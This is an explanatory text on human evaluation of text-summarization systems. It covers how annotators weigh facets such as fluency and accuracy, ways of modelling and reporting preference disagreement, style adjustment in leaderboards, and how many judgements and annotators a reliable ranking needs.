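An annotator choosing between an accurate but clumsy summary and a fluent but inaccurate one has to decide how much each quality matters. If annotators weigh these qualities differently, a system's win rate depends partly on who judged it. A preference ranking can then contradict the facet ratings even if nobody has made a mistake.

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) report what looks like an example in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*. They evaluated six systems that read the abstracts of several medical studies and write a conclusion about the treatment. The human-written conclusions came from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 generated conclusions with the human ones on separate facets, and five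 raters made 452 pairwise comparisons. The table gives each system's rank. "Topic" means that the patients, treatment and measured outcome match those in the human conclusion.

| System | Fluency | Topic | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
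| BART | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

LED-base-16k ranks first or second on every facet but only fourth in preferences. ITTC-2 ranks last on direction and strength but second in preferences, although 65% of its conclusions contain the same phrase, "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". The Spearman correlation between the preference ranking and the facet ranking is 0.71 for fluency, 0.54 for topic and 0.03 for both direction and strength. The five raters' individual rankings matched different facet rankings: one was close to fluency and topic, two were close to topic and direction, and two resembled hardly any facet ranking. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators weigh the facets differently.

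### Different weights or chance?

The raters may have weighed qualities differently, but the data can't establish it. Each rater judged a different selection of summaries. Four of them made 100 comparisons each, or about seven for each of the 15 pairs of systems, and the fifth made half as many. Suppose every rater would choose system X over system Y 60% of the time. A rater who compares them seven times still has a 29% chance of choosing Y more often. With four such raters, there is a 75% chance that at least one will choose Y more often, even though all four have the same preferences.

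The raters' rankings are steadier than this because they combine a system's results against all five opponents. But when Wang and colleagues redrew each rater's answers at random 10,000 times, the resulting combined rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original. A single rater's ranking is probably even less stable. Correlations over six systems are also noisy. They have a standard deviation of 0.45 when the two rankings are unrelated, and must reach at least 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

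Different weights also can't explain everything in the table. LED-base-16k ranks above BART-large on all four facets, so any weighted average of the facet scores puts it ahead. The raters still placed BART-large higher. This could be chance, or the raters may have responded to something the facets don't measure.

The raters were also asked which text "more accurately reflects the content of the target summary", not which was better overall. They should therefore have ignored fluency, but fluency had the highest correlation with their preferences. Fluency may have influenced their judgements of accuracy, or the correlation may again be due to chance. The facet rankings are uncertain too, because the two annotators' kappa was only 0.24 on whether the outcome matched.

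Recruiting more people does not solve the problem if each of them votes rarely. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users. However, the users had an average of 59 queries for 20 models, or about six votes per model, and basic Bradley–Terry gives infinite strength to a model that has won all its votes. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the gap between them is due to the method of calculation, not taste.

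### What a 60% win rate can hide

People who weigh qualities differently can disagree even if they see the same strengths and faults. Suppose everyone gives text A 4 for accuracy and 2 for fluency, and gives text B 2 for accuracy and 5 for fluency. The table shows the overall scores for two groups of annotators.

| Group | Weight of accuracy | Weight of fluency | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
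| 60% of annotators | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 40% of annotators | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Text A wins 60% of the votes. No annotator in the example finds the two texts similar, although such a narrow lead could suggest that they are. Other ways of combining the same opinions give other results. Weighting the qualities equally puts B ahead by 3.5 to 3.0. Averaging the annotators' own overall scores gives both texts 3.2.

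A win rate of 60% could also mean that every annotator is unsure and picks A 60% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) covers both cases by giving each annotator $h$ a probability $p_h$ of preferring A, so the expected win rate is the average of these probabilities. It treats fixed preferences as the special case where every $p_h$ is 0 or 1. If each annotator votes once, the two cases produce the same distribution of votes, and no statistical method can tell them apart.

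Asking the same people again can distinguish these cases. Members of the two certain groups would always repeat their choice, while the unsure annotators would repeat it only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Real annotators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose they repeat their choices 82% of the time but match each other only 66% of the time. The 82% would fit people who express their real preference with a probability of 0.9, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Two such people match 82% of the time if they share a preference and 18% if they have opposite ones. A match rate of 66% therefore means that they have opposite preferences in about a quarter of cases.

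### Preferences that may not exist

In the small repeat test of chatbot answers described earlier, people chose the same answer again in only 59–74% of cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people sometimes give judgements without having a settled preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training language models on human judgements.) They compared pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly the same thing. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot conversations, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale for 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, this happened for 240 of 673 pairs, though those requests were less alike. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

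The paper divides unstable answers into types that call for different treatment. A non-attitude is an answer given without a real opinion, and the evaluator should exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so a better question may help. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions. Only a genuine preference is evidence that annotators hold different values.

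The paper classes 25 of 44 repeated ratings (57%) as non-attitudes. The researchers had selected these 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the share among all ratings would be far lower.

Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. According to the abstract, this filtering shifted average ratings by over 13 points. In the body of the paper, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half should move the overall average by about half that.

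Filtering like this can also remove a point of view. The consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some of the people removed may have been more lenient. It is also unclear how far these results apply to summaries, because many of the ratings concern harm and values. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one text is clearly better.

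### Estimating the weights

Annotators may not know their own weights, but an evaluator can estimate them from votes and facet ratings of the same texts. To do this, the evaluator adds the difference between the two texts on each facet to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})$$

Here $\beta$ is the logarithm of a system's strength, $x_{A,k}$ is the rating of A's text on facet $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that facet. A standard logistic regression finds the strengths and weights that make the observed votes most likely.

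Suppose the weights are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for fluency, and the two systems have the same $\beta$. For the texts above, A is 2 points better on accuracy and 3 points worse on fluency, so the sum is $2 \times 0.9 - 3 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, and the model predicts that A wins 65% of the votes. If both weights were twice as large, accuracy would still have 69% of the total weight, but A would win 77% of the votes, because larger weights mean more consistent choices.

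With facets added, $\beta$ measures only the part of a system's success that the facets don't explain. A ranking by $\beta$ would ignore the systems' accuracy, which evaluators rarely want. The facet model helps explain votes, but the ordinary strengths are still the ones to use for ranking.

Like an average rating, the model assumes that the steps of each scale are equally large. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) provides some support for this from reviews of scientific papers. When the soundness and contribution scores were held at 2 or 3, the reviewers' overall score rose almost linearly with the presentation score. The assumption might well fail for invented facts in a summary, since a reader may reject the whole text because of one.

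Ratings and votes should preferably come from different people. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech, listeners first chose the better recording overall and could not change that choice once they were asked about six separate qualities. This kept the detailed questions from influencing the overall choice, but listeners could still adjust their detailed answers to justify it.

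Correlated facets make the weights unstable. If the more accurate text is nearly always the more fluent one too, the votes don't show which quality people like. If the differences in two facets have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At a correlation of 0.71, the value Mieskes and colleagues found between structure and coherence, this factor is 1.4, and the evaluator needs about twice as many comparisons for the same precision. At 0.9, the evaluator needs about five times as many. Pairs of texts in which the facets conflict, like A and B, help separate their effects.

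Finding out whether people differ requires separate weights for each annotator. A hierarchical model estimates these while pulling them towards the group's average, most strongly for annotators with few votes. It should not be confused with models that only measure how reliable each annotator is. In one such model, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests among others, annotator $u$ prefers text $i$ to text $j$ with probability

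$$P_u(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_u (s_i - s_j)}}$$

where $s$ is the shared quality score and $\gamma_u$ is the annotator's reliability. The model assumes a single correct order. Someone who consistently votes for fluency against an accuracy-minded majority therefore looks unreliable and loses influence, which makes the majority seem larger than it is.

### Do people undervalue accuracy?

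*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much weight people give to ten types of error when they rate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked which of the errors appeared in each of 900 texts. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by any criteria they liked. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors using Lasso regression, which sets weak weights to zero.

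Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. Four error types, including harmful content and bad grammar, got no weight, but each occurred in less than 1% of texts, so the study can't show whether people care about them.

A low weight for factual errors can mean that people don't mind them or that they don't notice them. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports the latter. They had models write in a more or less assertive tone and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. In cautious texts, they reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer. Overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68).

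Unreliable labels could lower the weight further. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. If workers miss some errors and mark others that aren't there, the marked texts differ less from the unmarked ones, and the regression underestimates how much real errors matter. An evaluator could find out whether readers care about an error by pointing it out and asking them to choose again.

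In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied 5,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts from a collection released by OpenAI. They used GPT-4 and simple text statistics to label each summary with factors such as "fluent", "long" or "no invented facts". They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the factors, ignoring those that both summaries shared and counting each remaining factor of the preferred summary as beating each remaining factor of the other. For example, if people prefer a long summary with one invented fact to a short one with none, "long" and "one invented fact" each beat both "short" and "no invented facts".

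| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Unambiguous | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 0.043 |
| No invented facts | 0.038 |
| Very long | 0.034 |
| Short | 0.014 |
| Many invented facts | 0.007 |

Among all the factors, having no invented facts ranked only seventh, and having many invented facts ranked last. Annotators favoured long summaries with high coverage more clearly for news articles than for Reddit posts.

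These strengths differ from regression weights because the method doesn't hold other factors constant. In the example above, "one invented fact" gets credit for a win that may be entirely due to length. Hu and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, but report that when they added meaningless factors as a check, none ended up near the top or bottom. The comparison between fluency and accuracy is also uneven. "Fluent" counts only when the other summary is not fluent, a serious fault, while "no invented facts" may count when the other summary has just one. The results show that people dislike summaries full of invented facts, but provide weaker evidence on whether a single false statement matters more than clumsy writing.

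Asking about each quality separately may not solve the problem. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Ranking the answers separately on each facet made model judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly help crowd workers. Annotators who don't check the facts when making an overall judgement may not check them when asked about accuracy either.

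### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

The same regression can remove the influence of a quality that an evaluator thinks should not count. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in length and formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the model behind the site's ranking. They measure length relative to the total:

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

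Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) then differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Here the ranking does use the adjusted strengths $\beta$, because the purpose is to leave style out. Suppose A's answers have 600 tokens, B's have 300, and A wins 55% of votes. The difference in length is 0.33, and the log-odds of A's win rate are 0.2. If the estimated weight of length is 0.6, length contributes $0.6 \times 0.33 \approx 0.2$ to the log-odds, which accounts for A's entire lead.

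Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

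The adjustment can remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the two effects. The same problem arises with summaries, since covering more facts usually takes more words.

An experiment can separate length from quality better than a regression can. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs generated at different levels of quality and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better outputs' advantage was associated with length, and that without this share annotators would have chosen the better output roughly 56% of the time. The estimate depends on an assumption about how length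 affects choices, and the rewriting may have changed more than length.

### Four ways to handle the disagreement

An evaluator who finds different weights still has to report something. The common remedies would describe the earlier example in different ways:

| Remedy | Result for texts A and B |
|---|---|
| Fix the use | A, if readers will act on the text without checking it |
| Set the weights openly | B with equal weights, A if accuracy has more than 60% of the weight |
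| Report by group | A wins every vote in one group and none in the other |
| Let each annotator weigh | A wins 60% |

Specifying what the text will be used for gives annotators a common reason to value one quality over another. The evidence that this changes which system wins is weaker than it first appears. The table gives the full results for CNN and Daily Mail articles from the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, in which three professional proofreaders did the ranking. Each figure is the win rate of the first system in the pair.

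| Instruction | StableLM vs GPT-4 | StableLM vs FlanT5 | FlanT5 vs GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in order of preference | 21% | 54% | 21% |
| Assume you are monitoring important world events | 20% | 47% | 27% |
| Which best captures the main details? | 69% | 76% | 27% |
| Which has the fewest unnecessary details? | 5% | 42% | 30% |

The 76% quoted earlier for StableLM against GPT-4 comes from the paper's text. The paper's chart, which this section uses, shows 69% for that pair and 76% for StableLM against FlanT5, so the text probably gives the figure for the wrong pair, although StableLM beats GPT-4 on main details with either figure.

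However, only the instruction about world events describes a use. It changed the three win rates by 1, 7 and 6 points, and with 100 articles the standard error of a win rate is up to 5 points. The large reversal came from asking about a single facet. Shaib and colleagues' results therefore show clearly that the winner depends on which facet people judge, but not that it depends on how the text will be used.

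Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested the effect of adding context to questions for chatbots. The context listed details about the user's needs, such as their budget for a trip. Sometimes only the judges saw it, and sometimes the chatbots did too. In each setting, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of majority votes for each chatbot, excluding ties.

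| Chatbots | No context | Judges only | Chatbots and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

When only the human judges saw the context, the winner stayed the same in every pair. Two winners changed once the chatbots saw it too, probably because the answers were different, not because people weighed them differently. When only the model judges saw the context, the winner changed in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost tied. Human agreement rose by 3 to 9 points with context, but only one of the six increases was significant. An evaluator who specifies what a summary will be used for should therefore include that use in the system's instructions as well as in the question to annotators.

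Stating the weights openly lets readers see the value judgement and change it. In the swimming-pool example, System A scored 5 for fluency and 3 for coverage, System B scored 2 and 5, and both scored 5 for accuracy. A therefore ranks above B unless coverage has more than 1.5 times the weight of fluency. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting a single average, because readers can decide whether coverage matters that much to them. System A also scores at least as high as System C on every facet, so no choice of weights can put C ahead.

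The weight given to a quality has little effect if scores for that quality hardly vary. If all systems score between 4.8 and 5 for fluency, even giving fluency half of the total weight barely affects the ranking. A weighted average also allows good style to make up for a false statement. If that is unacceptable, the evaluator can set a minimum score for accuracy and apply the weights only to texts that meet it.

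**Reporting by group** shows disagreements that an overall ranking can hide. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 chatbots from 23,404 people in the US and UK. Their Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a general strength plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and weights the groups by their share of the population. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

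This doesn't prove that older and younger people weigh qualities differently, because participants chose their own topics and the age groups may have asked about different things. Many lower-ranked chatbots were also too close in strength to separate, so small changes can move them several places. To measure how groups weigh qualities, a study would need all of them to judge the same texts. It should also choose the groups in advance, because comparing enough groups will turn up some differences by chance. For summaries, it may be more useful to divide people by their knowledge of the subject than by age.

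Letting each annotator decide how much each quality matters takes the least preparation. The result describes the preferences of the people who took part, so they should resemble the intended readers. Errors the annotators miss won't count against a text, and the majority's preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

These remedies can be combined. For a news summarizer, an evaluator could state what the summaries are for, have trained annotators check the facts, and ask ordinary readers which of the summaries that pass they prefer overall. Readers then decide how to weigh fluency against coverage, but they can't choose a summary that failed the fact check. If a few dozen repeated comparisons show that each reader chooses consistently but readers disagree with each other, the evaluator should report the split as well as the win rate.

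## How many judgements a ranking needs

A win rate depends partly on which articles and annotators happened to be in the study. Repeating the study with new articles and annotators will give a somewhat different win rate, and possibly a different ranking. An evaluator therefore needs enough judgements to make this variation small compared with the gaps between the systems.

### Sources of variation

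Instances differ because one summarizer may handle court rulings better and another football reports. Annotators differ because they weigh qualities differently. One person's answers also vary when the same comparison comes up again. If every annotator judges every instance, the variance of the average difference between two systems is:

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

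Here $N$, $A$ and $n$ are the numbers of instances, annotators and judgements. The standard deviations $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_A$ measure the variation between instances and between annotators, and $\sigma_E$ measures all other variation, including each annotator's own inconsistency. If the same three people judge the same 100 articles a second time, $n$ doubles but $N$ and $A$ stay the same, so only the last term shrinks.

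In Riley and colleagues' data on professional translators, averaging over documents removed much, but not all, of the raters' disagreement about the order of the systems. On a single document, two raters' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, τ rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

### Judgements that are not independent

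Two judgements that share an annotator or an instance partly repeat the same information. Suppose systems X and Y are equally good overall, but each annotator slightly prefers one and chooses it 60% of the time. Three annotators compare 100 pairs of summaries each. The chance that all three prefer the same system is one in four, and that system then wins about 60% of the comparisons. This difference will nearly always be significant in a test that treats the 300 votes as independent. Including the cases where the annotators split two to one, the test gives a false positive about 39% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

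If each annotator gives $m$ judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judgements are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.04, so the 300 votes are worth about 60. If 60 annotators had given five votes each, the votes would have been worth about 259.

Steen and Markert measured how often significance tests find a difference between summarisation systems that are equally good. They fitted a model to real ratings of summaries, then removed the differences in quality between systems but kept those between annotators and between documents. For each study design, they used the model to generate 2,000 artificial studies, all with 100 documents and three ratings per summary, and applied two common tests at the 5% level. With only three annotators in total, the tests found a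 false difference in about 40% of studies. With 60, the error rate was still about 3 points too high. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single document and the researchers averaged the ratings for each document, which is rarely practical.

They suggest two remedies. An evaluator can use a statistical model that includes annotators and documents, like the one described earlier for ratings, or give each group of annotators its own block of articles and treat each block's average as one data point. Their study had 60 annotators in 20 blocks, which gives 20 independent data points. The second remedy requires planning, because a crowdsourcing task that lets people judge as many texts as they like will probably not produce separate blocks.

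Readers of published studies often can't tell how serious the problem is. Of the 95 studies in Steen and Markert's survey, 58 did not give the total number of annotators, and 25 of the other 37 had five or fewer. In 34 studies the researchers used a t-test or an analysis of variance, both of which assume independence, and in 47 they reported no statistical analysis.

### The same instances for every system

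Scoring all systems on the same instances reduces noise in the comparison without requiring more judgements. Some articles are hard to summarize, and every system gets lower ratings on them. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 100, and that article difficulty contributes a standard deviation of 15 points and everything else contributes 10. If systems X and Y each summarize a different set of 100 articles, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings is 2.5 points. If they summarize the same 100, the effect of difficulty cancels out and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. With separate sets, each system would need to summarize 325 articles to reach that precision.

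The significance test also has to use the pairing, by testing the difference between the two systems' scores on each article. Pairwise preferences are already paired, but an evaluator who compares several systems with one baseline should still use the same articles for all of them.

In simulations, Riley and colleagues separated the benefit of having the same rater judge every system from the benefit of having that rater judge the same documents. Rankings were much more stable when each rater judged equally many translations from every system, but of different documents, than when assignment was unrestricted. They were generally more stable still when the rater judged all systems' translations of the same document.

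### Sample size for a win rate

To plan a study, an evaluator chooses two error rates. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring a difference between equal systems, usually 5%. The power $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%. If a system's true win rate is $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed to show that it differs from 50% is approximately:

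$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For the usual choices, the two $z$ values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. When both terms in the numerator are divided by $\sqrt{n}$, the first is how far the observed win rate must be from 50% to count as significant, and the second is the extra margin needed for the observed rate to pass this limit 80% of the time.

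| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 785 instead of 783 and 196 instead of 194. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the comparisons needed. These figures include only votes with a winner, so if a fifth of votes are ties and the evaluator drops them, getting 194 decisive votes takes about 243 comparisons. The figures also apply only if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance and doesn't stop at the first significant result.

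Most studies are smaller than this. In Steen and Markert's survey, the most common size was 20–34 documents (41 of 95 studies), and only four studies used more than 100. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 generated texts. With one vote per instance, 100 instances give 80% power only if the better system's true win rate is at least 64%. The required rate rises to 69% with 50 instances and about 80% with 20. Even the median of 170 samples that Mei and colleagues found in recent papers requires about 61%. Extra annotators per instance help, but the gain is less than proportional to their number.

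Ratings and other scores have the same problem. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) calculates statistical power for comparing systems that summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. It measures the gap between two systems in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a human summary's words that a system's summary contains. With the usual 50–100 articles, power reached 80% only for systems more than 5 points apart. For systems 1–2 points apart, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

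Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If the true win rate is 60%, a study with 50 comparisons gets a significant result in favour of the better system only about a quarter of the time, and only when the observed win rate is at least 64%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), an analysis of rating studies from one conference, reports slightly smaller effects in larger studies. The trend was weak, but it is what one would expect if researchers tend to publish significant results.

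Lee recommends a pilot of 30–100 votes to estimate the lead, and then calculating the sample size from that estimate. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 votes implies that the full study needs 731 votes for 90% power. But the pilot's 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the full study might need only about 60 votes or, if the true win rate is close to 50%, more than anyone could collect. A pilot can reveal a large lead, but when the lead is small, it seems better to base the sample size on the smallest lead that would change the decision.

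Many comparisons need few judgements. Lee examined 34 pairs of chatbots in Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes. In the median pair, the stronger chatbot won 82% of votes, a lead that takes 26 votes to detect with 90% power. The stronger chatbot's share was within 10 percentage points of 50% in only six pairs, and the median pair among those needed about 500 votes. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have small leads. But an evaluator choosing between two good systems may well face a close pair.

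### Are 50 instances enough?

Shaib and colleagues conclude that 50 judged articles are enough to establish which of two summarizers people prefer. They repeatedly drew samples of 25 or 50 articles from each set of 100 and checked whether each sample had the same winner as the full set. They report that the samples of 50 always did.

This method can't show that 50 instances are enough, because it takes the result from the 100 articles as correct. Suppose two systems are equally good, but system A happens to win on 60 of the 100 articles. If the evaluator repeatedly draws 50 of these articles with replacement, A will be ahead in about 90% of the samples, so most samples will give the same wrong ranking as the full set.

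For one of their pairs, even 100 articles were too few to show which system people prefer. StableLM beat FlanT5 in 54% of comparisons on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Even if the three annotators' votes were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 48% to 60%. The paper's chart gives win rates of 72–78% for this pair in samples of 50. Random samples should average close to 54%, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

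Fifty instances can be enough to detect a large lead. In six of the nine overall comparisons, the winner had a win rate of at least 79%, a lead that about 20 independent comparisons can detect. The other three win rates were 68%, 58% and 54%, and detecting those leads would take about 58, 300 and 1,200 comparisons. A single proofreader judged all the XSum summaries, so more articles from that collection would only have measured this person's taste more precisely.

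### More instances or more annotators per instance?

With a budget of 300 votes, an evaluator can collect one vote on each of 300 articles or three votes on each of 100. Suppose system A's overall win rate is 60%, but the share of people who prefer A varies between articles with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a different person gives every vote, the results are:

| Design | Standard error of the win rate | Equivalent number of independent votes |
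|---|---|---|
| 300 articles, 1 vote each | 2.8 points | 300 |
| 100 articles, 3 votes each | 3.3 points | 225 |
| 30 articles, 10 votes each | 4.5 points | 120 |

A second vote on the same article averages out differences between people, but a vote on a new article does this too and also averages out differences between articles. One vote per article is therefore best whenever the judging is the only cost. If each article also costs $c_I$ to prepare and each vote costs $c_J$, the best number of votes per article is:

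$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_J} \cdot \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_I^2}}$$

In the example, $\sigma_E^2$ covers all variation between votes on the same article, and the ratio of the variances is 5. If preparing an article costs as much as one vote, the best number of votes per article is about two.

Tests on real judgements support using one judgement per text. Steen and Markert found that, at the same cost, collecting one rating per summary gave more statistical power than collecting several, and produced system scores at least as close to those of the full study. In Riley and colleagues' simulations, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

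*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) appears to recommend the opposite. It concludes that collecting more responses per item is often more effective than adding items, and usually recommends more than 10. But it studies a different task, in which two models label texts and researchers measure how well each model matches people's labels. The best split between items and responses per item depends on the measure. Accuracy against the most common label usually did best with about one response per item. In one simulation with 2,500 responses in total, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one response per item and in 65% with ten. Measures that compare the whole spread of answers did better with many responses per item, since a single answer can't show how divided people are about a text.

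In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in simulated numerical ratings. Collecting as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile when they measured each model's average error, but adding items helped more when they counted the items on which each model came closer to people's ratings. Extra responses make an item's score more precise, but often don't change which model wins on that item. An evaluator who ranks summarizers by win rate or average rating should therefore still prefer more items to more responses per item.

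The total number of annotators matters too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated such simulations while tracking who gave each answer. In one dataset, 123 people had each judged the same 350 conversations for safety. For a comparison of accuracy with 5,000 responses, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had answered and 0.045 when it accounted for who had answered. For toxic comments, which people had labelled in batches of 20, accounting for who had answered raised the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500 responses. The simulations covered only a few budgets, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

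A good design for ranking systems against each other therefore uses many instances and many annotators, and has one annotator judge all the systems' texts for a given instance. The evaluator can still measure agreement if more than one annotator judges a small share of the instances, perhaps a tenth. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving annotators equal workloads. This made rankings more stable for English–German but less stable for English–Chinese, and they attribute the English–Chinese result to unusually noisy judgements of single documents.

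### Bootstrapping a ranking

A bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would change in a new study by drawing new data sets from the existing one. It draws as many instances as the original study had, and the evaluator looks at how much the results vary. If every annotator judged every instance, the steps are:

1. Draw $N$ instances from the $N$ in the study, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
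2. Draw $A$ annotators from the $A$ in the study in the same way.
3. For each judgement, multiply the number of times its instance appears by the number of times its annotator appears, and count the judgement that many times.
4. Compute the win rates or Bradley–Terry strengths and rank the systems.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. A system's 95% rank interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its ranks.

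If separate groups of annotators judged separate batches, Pandita and colleagues draw the batches first, then instances and annotators within each batch. In both cases, all systems' results for an instance should stay together so that the comparison remains paired.

For StableLM and FlanT5, redrawing 100 articles with replacement from the original 100 would put FlanT5 ahead in roughly 8–21% of draws, depending on how closely the three annotators agreed. This would have shown how uncertain StableLM's lead was. Redrawing the annotators too would add more uncertainty, but three people are too few to measure it well, since one draw in nine contains the same person three times. A bootstrap also can't detect an unrepresentative sample, such as one taken entirely from one newspaper, because every draw comes from that same sample.

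### Tied groups and many comparisons

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce about two false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false difference to at most 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.11% per pair. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power then takes 417 independent comparisons per pair instead of 194. If the evaluator plans only to compare one new system with the other nine, 324 per pair are enough.

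Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Steen and Markert used Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing all pairs. Their coherence ratings produced this ranking:

| Source of the summaries | Average rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
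| BART | 5.25 | 1 |
| Pointer generator | 4.81 | 2 |
| Human reference | 4.33 | 3–4 |
| Abstractive sentence rewriter | 4.17 | 3–4 |
| Seneca | 3.52 | 5 |

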